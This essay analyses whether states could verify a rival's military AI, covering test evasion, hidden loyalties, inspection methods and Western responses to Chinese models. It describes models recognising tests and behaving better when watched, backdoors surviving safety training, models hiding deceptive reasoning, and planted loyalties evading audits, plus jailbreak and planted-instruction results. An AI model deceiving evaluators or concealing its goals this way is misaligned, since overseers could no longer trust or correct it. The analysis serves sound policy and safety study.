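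A rival would need to check that a model has not been retrained since it was tested. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's refusals, so a test passed in March is weak evidence of how the model will behave in April. Aarne and Petrie note that even with guarantees built into the chips, a state could evade rules on *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model) by tampering with only a few chips. Removing a refusal is therefore among the hardest violations to catch, although it may be the one that matters most to the rival.

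A rival would need to know that X has no hidden model. X might train a second system in a secret data centre, or across many small ones. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that training runs spread out in this way will soon lose little efficiency. X could more easily keep a copy of its model from before the refusals were added. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gate. That kind of check would be harder for AI, because a missile needs a railway wagon or a large truck, whereas a person could carry a model's weights out on a few storage drives.

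### What tests reveal about a disposition

Even if Y were sure it was testing the right model, it would learn only how the model behaves in the situations Y thought to test. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to reach a coin at the end of an obstacle course. The coin was always at the far right during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand edge. During training nobody could have told "get the coin" from "go right", because both produced the same behaviour. Similarly, an AI that would always refuse to attack Y and one that refuses to attack anybody until a war starts would pass the same peacetime tests.

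Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when Anthropic suppressed that awareness. This evidence comes from a 2025 model tested by its own developer. A state that wanted to deceive a foreign inspector would have more reason to train its AI to recognise tests.

More testing would help Y catch a deceptive model if the model's mistakes were independent. A model that recognised 99 tests in every 100, and gave itself away on the one it missed, would then have a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000. But if all the tests take place in the same inspection centre, or share some other clue, a model that notices the clue will pass all 1,000. To prevent this, Y would have to hide its tests among the model's real work, which X would be unlikely to permit in its military systems.

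Further training does not reliably remove a disposition that someone has trained into a model. In a January 2024 study that CNAS cites, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave well unless a particular trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived safety training designed to remove such faults. Later Anthropic work applied safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. Afterwards, the models seemed well behaved on questions like those used in the training but remained misaligned on other tasks.

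Reading a model's reasoning may help. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes state in it that they intend to deceive. CNAS warns that if government buyers penalise developers for such passages, developers may train models to stop writing them, which would hide the problem. Inspection by an adversary would create the same incentive, because a state that knows its rival reads the reasoning has a motive to make it look innocent.

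### Detecting a hidden loyalty

Y may also want to know whether the AI serves X's government or secretly serves a faction or a company executive. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a leading, publicly deployed model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People discovered that behavior, but a deliberately concealed loyalty would be harder to find.

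So far, auditors have been better at finding hidden goals and loyalties when they could see how a model was made. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested small models with a planted loyalty. Questioning the models failed unless the auditor already knew whom they served, and even then it worked at most 17 per cent of the time. Checking the training data worked better.

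Foreign inspectors would usually have less access than X's own auditors, because the weights and training data are what X most wants to keep from them. X's government has a strong reason to use its auditors, since a hidden loyalty would threaten it first, but Y might have to take X's word that they found nothing. CNAS says that verifying whether a model is trustworthy remains difficult even with full access. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether researchers can find such loyalties by examining a model's internal workings, or remove them afterwards.

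### What is easier to check

Inspectors are more likely to succeed when they check hardware. Advanced chips are expensive and come from a few factories, and large training runs need thousands of them in buildings with enormous power supplies. Because the stock is finite, each chip inspectors account for leaves less capacity for secret work. Harack and colleagues judged which agreements states could verify in 2025 and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

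| Subject of the agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips with another state | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a common project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules on what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

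Weapons are hard to check because they move around and armies keep their workings secret. The data-centre entry depends on states building and installing new verification equipment, and the five years start only when that work begins.

Baker and colleagues identify six ways to check large-scale computing:

- security features inside the chips;
- devices that tap the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw;
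- programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- spying.

According to a working paper based on 18 expert interviews, each verification method could eventually provide separate evidence of compliance. The three methods that depend on people could start soonest. A determined state could probably get around the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems. The paper had not yet gone through peer review.

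All six work best on big projects. Suppose each person who takes part in a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If a secret training run needs 300 people, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of them will report it. If five people can retrain a finished model, the chance is about 5 per cent. It would be lower in a police state, unless whistleblowers had a safe way to reach the inspectors.

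Measuring chip use has a similar limit. If X owns a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of their use, work equivalent to 10,000 chips could still be secret. That could include some large-scale AI work, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of chips over several months. Ten thousand chips would be far too few to match the training of the leading models, which was approaching hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025, but they would be more than enough to retrain an existing model or run many copies of it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that powerful AI may be dangerous even when used on a small scale, though they think chip features and data taps might eventually make it possible to monitor such use.

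Governments have accepted imperfect checks before. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told senators considering the 1987 missile treaty that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Imperfect checks could also work for a rule on large training runs, because a small violation would give the violator only a small advantage. But one unrestricted copy of an AI might be enough to plan an attack, so such checks would not be enough for a rule on what an AI must refuse.

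Even a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would be hard to verify, though it covers few systems and both sides want it. X could show Y's officers a launch control room where people have to turn the keys, but that would prove only that people carry out the final step. Y could not see whether the order came from X's president, whether an AI had recommended it, or whether the president had approved the recommendation after ten seconds' thought. To find out, Y would need access to X's nuclear command system, which X would almost certainly refuse. Biden and Xi's affirmation that humans should keep control is therefore mostly a statement of intent, which nobody can verify by Harack and colleagues' standard. It may still be worth having, because X has little to gain from breaking it.

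### What an inspection gives away

Governments also refuse inspections when they have nothing forbidden to hide. Harack and colleagues describe this problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. One of their examples is Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in the 1990s partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus protecting him. His obstruction helped persuade foreign governments that he was hiding weapons, but the coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 found no stockpiles.

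AI makes the trade-off between verification and security severe because an inspector who can copy a model's weights can take the model, which a nuclear inspector cannot do with a warhead. Y's inspectors might also learn which inputs confuse the system, or find the data centres Y would want to bomb in a war. If X hid its most sensitive chips for good military reasons, Y could not tell this from cheating.

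Y also has secrets to protect during the inspection. If X knew the test questions in advance, it could train the AI to pass only those. A test for dangerous biological knowledge may contain such knowledge.

### Inspectors that report only a verdict

Cryptography offers a partial way out. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, explains that two parties can agree on a piece of code, run it on private data inside protected hardware, and see only the result. Human inspectors remember what they saw, whereas both sides can examine code in advance to make sure that it stores and transmits nothing else. For great powers he proposes an arrangement that would work roughly as follows:

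1. X runs its AI on hardware that records a *cryptographic commitment*, a fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing them.
2. X later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both states guard.
3. Equipment there confirms that the data match the fingerprint, so X cannot substitute a cleaner set.
4. Y's secret tests run on X's secret data.
5. Both states receive the result, and neither sees the other's material.

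Parts of this already work. In a demonstration, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. They used *confidential computing*, a commercial technology that protects data while a chip processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but is not confident it would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A version that could protect state secrets needs a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

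One reason for the gap, according to Aarne and Petrie, is that chip companies hurry to release new products and cut corners on security testing, and their customers are poorly placed to notice. They suggest, among other things, that each bloc design the tamper-proof enclosures for the chips that the other bloc uses. Each would then want to design an enclosure that the other could not open.

These methods mainly address secrecy and whether X tested the model it uses. They do not provide a test that can distinguish real restraint from a convincing pretence. An *AI inspector* might do more. Y could place an AI system inside the neutral data centre, let it read X's training records, internal messages and logs of past orders, and have it report only whether X had complied. The two states would then erase it. Hendrycks and Khoja have suggested using AI to help inspect data centres. However, the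 demonstration by OpenMined and its partners ran agreed code, which is much simpler, and no government appears to have let a rival's AI examine its military systems.

If X and Y used an AI inspector, they would have to establish whom it obeyed, using the same weak methods that led them to want an inspector. X would suspect that an inspector built by Y had instructions to smuggle out secrets, and Y would suspect that one built by X was loyal to X. Checking the inspector would be somewhat easier than checking a military AI, because it could be a small model that both sides trained together on data both had seen, and it would contain no military secrets. But it would also have to be clever enough to catch a more powerful system that was trying to fool it.

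A verdict without reasons is also hard to dispute. Suppose the inspector wrongly reports a violation in 1 per cent of its 500 inspections a year. X would face about five false accusations annually, and could clear itself only by revealing the material that the sealed inspection was meant to protect. A second, separately built inspector could repeat any inspection that ended in an accusation. If the two made their mistakes independently, both would wrongly accuse X only about once in 20 years. But two inspectors trained on similar data might well make the same mistake, and Y would have to decide how to treat X while waiting for the second verdict.

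## How governments have read each other's aligned models

No government has let a rival inspect the AI that serves its armed forces, so the closest evidence of how a state reacts to a rival's aligned AI comes from chatbots. Chinese models largely comply with their government's rule that AI for the public must uphold "core socialist values", so they are aligned by their regulator's standard. Several Western governments have called these models a threat and ordered officials to stop using them.

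The comparison with Y is loose because a rule about what a chatbot may say shows how far a government can shape an AI to its wishes, but not whether a military system would sink a ship on command. Western officials also want their own companies to outsell China's, which makes it harder to tell what they really fear.

### What the Chinese regulator asks for

The interim measures of 2023 state the duty in general terms, and a technical standard of February 2024 turned it into a test. A company must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. Of the questions it is asked, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those from the first set and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those from the second. The second set has to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss these subjects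 in a way the regulator accepts and cannot pass by refusing every political question.

In Christiano's terms, such a model has two principals. It tries to do what the user wants when asked for a recipe, but it does what the Chinese government wants when asked about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A foreign user may not realise that anyone else influences its answers.

### What the models say about China

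In July 2025, Reuters reported, based on an internal memo, that American officials had been scoring Chinese models' answers on how closely they followed Beijing's official line. Later that month, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate China's leading models and publish the results.

CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. That ratio alone does not show how often either group repeated them.

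In December 2025, CAISI published a second evaluation, this time of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI asked it politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model went along with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. In Chinese, it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These scores can't be compared with those from the September evaluation because CAISI had since added more questions.

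The gap between languages fits rules meant to control what people in China read. If Beijing had wanted Kimi mainly to persuade Americans, it would presumably have wanted the model to be more persuasive in English.

Outside researchers have also found the effect, but only on subjects sensitive in China. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint, measures how far a model's answers depart from those of a group of comparison models, which avoids having to decide which answers are correct. DeepSeek-R1 departed from the group in all ten categories of a 100-question set on subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 questions about contentious American politics. The comparison models were mostly Western, and the preprint notes that a group of Asian models might have given a different result.

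A copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service showed no such departure on the Chinese questions. Whatever the cause, a government that tests one copy of a model may learn little about another copy its citizens use.

These results support Western critics' first inference, that the models could influence their users. The models do lean towards the party's line on subjects it cares about, but the tests measure only what the models write, not whether readers come to believe it.

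### What Beijing can make a developer do

Critics also infer that the Chinese state has power over the companies, and the evidence for this is strong. The models' compliance is part of that evidence, since the companies trained them to say what the government wants. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. Their chairmen, both Republicans, write that developers of Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing". They cite state investment funds, subsidised computing and an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The US Department of War had already added Alibaba and Baidu, which both make AI models, to its list of Chinese military companies in June, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

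The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied mainly on this power when it banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) summarises the department's reasoning. DeepSeek's servers are in China, and Chinese law gives the state wide access to companies' systems, so anything an American official typed into DeepSeek's app could reach Chinese intelligence.

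That argument is convincing for the app but much weaker for the model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can run the model on their own computers without sending their prompts elsewhere. Beijing can tell DeepSeek how to train its next model, but it cannot change or recall copies that people have already downloaded. In this respect, a downloaded foreign model is safer than X's military AI, which X's government could retrain overnight without Y's knowledge.

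China could still stop supplying new versions. The committees' chairmen warn that depending on models that are cheap to adopt may become costly, and note that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. In October 2026 Beijing proposed restrictions on exports of certain advanced AI models, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Such a rule would partly work against any aim of getting Chinese models into as many American companies as possible.

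### Whether the models contain hidden sabotage

The third inference is the most alarming and has the least support. The best-known evidence is a November 2025 report by CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied the context of each request. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* describes 121 contexts, each run five times on every task, for a total of 30,250 tests. Some contexts were neutral, such as "for a financial institution". Lawfare explains that others were political, such as for an organisation run by Uyghurs or by Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

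CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that, with no added context, DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases, a rate competitive with Western open models. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike called almost 50 and headlines rounded to 50. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests connected with Falun Gong, although it had planned a valid answer in its written reasoning.

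The refusals look like ordinary censorship. The weaker code is harder to interpret. Each context had 250 tests, so Tibet's 27.2 per cent means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If all 121 contexts had a true rate of 19 per cent, the worst would be expected to reach about 25 per cent by chance. The Tibet figure is somewhat above that, and CrowdStrike found the effect especially in contexts the party would dislike, which chance would not explain. So the effect is probably real, but the Tibet figure alone makes it look more certain than it is.

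Even if the effect is real, it may not be sabotage. Four in five answers were still sound under baseline conditions and nearly three in four with Tibet in the prompt, so if this was a deliberate trap, it was strangely unreliable. An accidental cause is at least as plausible. Earlier in 2025, researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, a side effect called *emergent misalignment*. Training a model to treat Uyghurs or Falun Gong as suspect might similarly affect the code it writes for them. A Uyghur organisation using R1 would then receive worse software even though no one intended it.

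DHS warned that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware", but the research it cited found security holes in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is separate software from the models. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, writes that nobody has backed the fear of hidden backdoors with solid evidence. Hidden behaviour is hard to detect even with good access, so this lack of evidence should reassure Washington only a little, but it is a poor basis for claiming that backdoors exist.

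Much of what American evaluators found was carelessness. In CAISI's September tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Beijing's enemies could exploit these faults as easily as Beijing could, and the faults are evidence of weak safety work rather than secret loyalty.

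Recent official worries concern that kind of openness more than ideology. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, covered hacking and did not examine political content. On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. According to the congressional report, by September an American developer judged the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu comparable at building cyberattacks to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Such a model is dangerous because of who might use it, and Beijing's control over it would,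 if anything, reduce that danger.

### What is in force

Governments began by restricting DeepSeek on their own devices. The US Defense Information Systems Agency banned it in January 2025, and the Commerce Department told its staff in March not to use it, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it in February 2025. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) also lists Belgium, Italy and Taiwan as prohibiting officials from using it, and Canada, India and the Netherlands as restricting it.

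The DHS order replaced separate American agency rules with a general one. The secretary signed it on 24 July 2026, but the department didn't publish it until October. Orders from the Department of War and the director of national intelligence cover the systems that the DHS order leaves out. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that those two orders give no reasons. The table shows the status of American measures at the start of December 2026.

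| Measure | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order on DeepSeek | Civilian agencies, which must remove it and stop buying it | In force, with yearly review and possible exceptions |
| War Department and intelligence orders on DeepSeek | National security and intelligence systems | In force |
| Listing of Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies | The two companies and those who deal with them | In force since June |
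| Sanctions on makers of Chinese open models, or a ban on American cloud companies dealing with them | Private companies | The White House considered these in the summer and backed off |
| Ban on all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure | Agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators | A recommendation in the November congressional report |

The DHS order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, however those companies have changed the models. The rule depends on where a model comes from, so an agency could not keep even a retrained copy that answered every question about Tiananmen frankly, unless it won an exception. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the department also mentioned the risk of biased or inaccurate content, but that most of its case concerned data and security.

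The American response to DeepSeek is relevant to Y's problem because officials distrusted the state behind the company, and good behaviour by the model would have done little to change that. They did not say that DeepSeek would be acceptable if it obeyed its regulator less. However, they were deciding what to allow on their own computers, and a ban does little harm to an agency that can use American alternatives. A decision to attack a rival's data centre would need much better evidence.

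Commercial interests also shaped the debate. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing The New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on national security grounds, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies would lock in their market position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money. When CAISI published its September evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to declare that American AI "dominates". A buyer in a third country might reasonably want a test from someone with less at stake.

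US officials took a harder view of the companies anyway. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. That is a weaker charge than directing it, and Beijing dismisses the whole accusation.

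### Developers who use the models anyway

Many American companies have decided the risk is acceptable. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports what three of them told the congressional investigators. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built the main model of its Cursor coding tool on one from Moonshot AI. The models are cheap and adaptable, and the government's orders do not bind these private companies.

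Some developers have removed the censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions that the original avoided. Albergotti reports a later experiment by CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, which trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, a DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

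CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar one that did not mention it, and had models from four other developers judge the answers. The censorship did not carry over. But CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not explain why the censorship was lost. It also sells distilled models, though none based on Chinese ones.

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* is less reassuring. In its tests, developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove what the party calls public opinion guidance, which means steering a discussion rather than refusing to have it. The two findings can both be true, because CTGT trained a new model on DeepSeek's answers, with financial work in mind, whereas a developer who adapts a Chinese model starts with the original's weights and whatever is in them. Refusals are also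 easier to notice and train away than answers that leave out awkward facts.

The ease of retraining should reassure Y only in part. Albergotti points out that anyone who can remove Chinese censorship from a model can also remove other limits, including those on hacking.

### American models seen from Beijing

Chinese observers have made similar inferences about American AI, sometimes from less evidence. DeepMind, an American-owned company based in London, built AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. AlphaGo had no political opinions and could only play Go. Yet Chinese military researchers consistently linked its abilities to American state power, according to a 2025 study by Xiao that Patell and Guest quote. They saw a private company's abilities as an extension of its government's.

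Patell and Guest conclude that foreign governments may believe American companies and the US government are closely linked even when they are not. Beijing's relationship with its own companies may encourage this mistake. Assuming such a link also protects against a worse mistake, because a government that treated DeepMind as merely a game company might have been slow to see what the same methods could do elsewhere.

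Chinese state media have also expressed fear of American influence. In February 2023 China Daily warned that ChatGPT could help the US government spread disinformation. Chinese critics gained a better argument when Trump, on the day he released the AI Action Plan, ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. It does not cover chatbots for the public, so it is far narrower than China's measures, but a Chinese official could still point out that the US government judges the politics of its own suppliers' models as well as those of Chinese models.

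Beijing objected to the US DeepSeek ban on trade grounds. Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, quotes the foreign ministry's complaint that Washington was overstretching national security. The commerce ministry added that the ban ignored the consensus between the two presidents, who had agreed in September to continue talking about AI. Neither ministry's argument addressed the evidence of censorship, which is how the product should work under China's own rules.

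In March 2026 the Chinese defence ministry warned about unrestricted military use of American models, which is more dangerous than a chatbot's opinions. The Chinese researchers who had treated AlphaGo as an arm of the American state had little evidence beyond who owned its developer. By the end of 2026, later researchers could also cite the Department of War's pressure on Anthropic to drop its limits.
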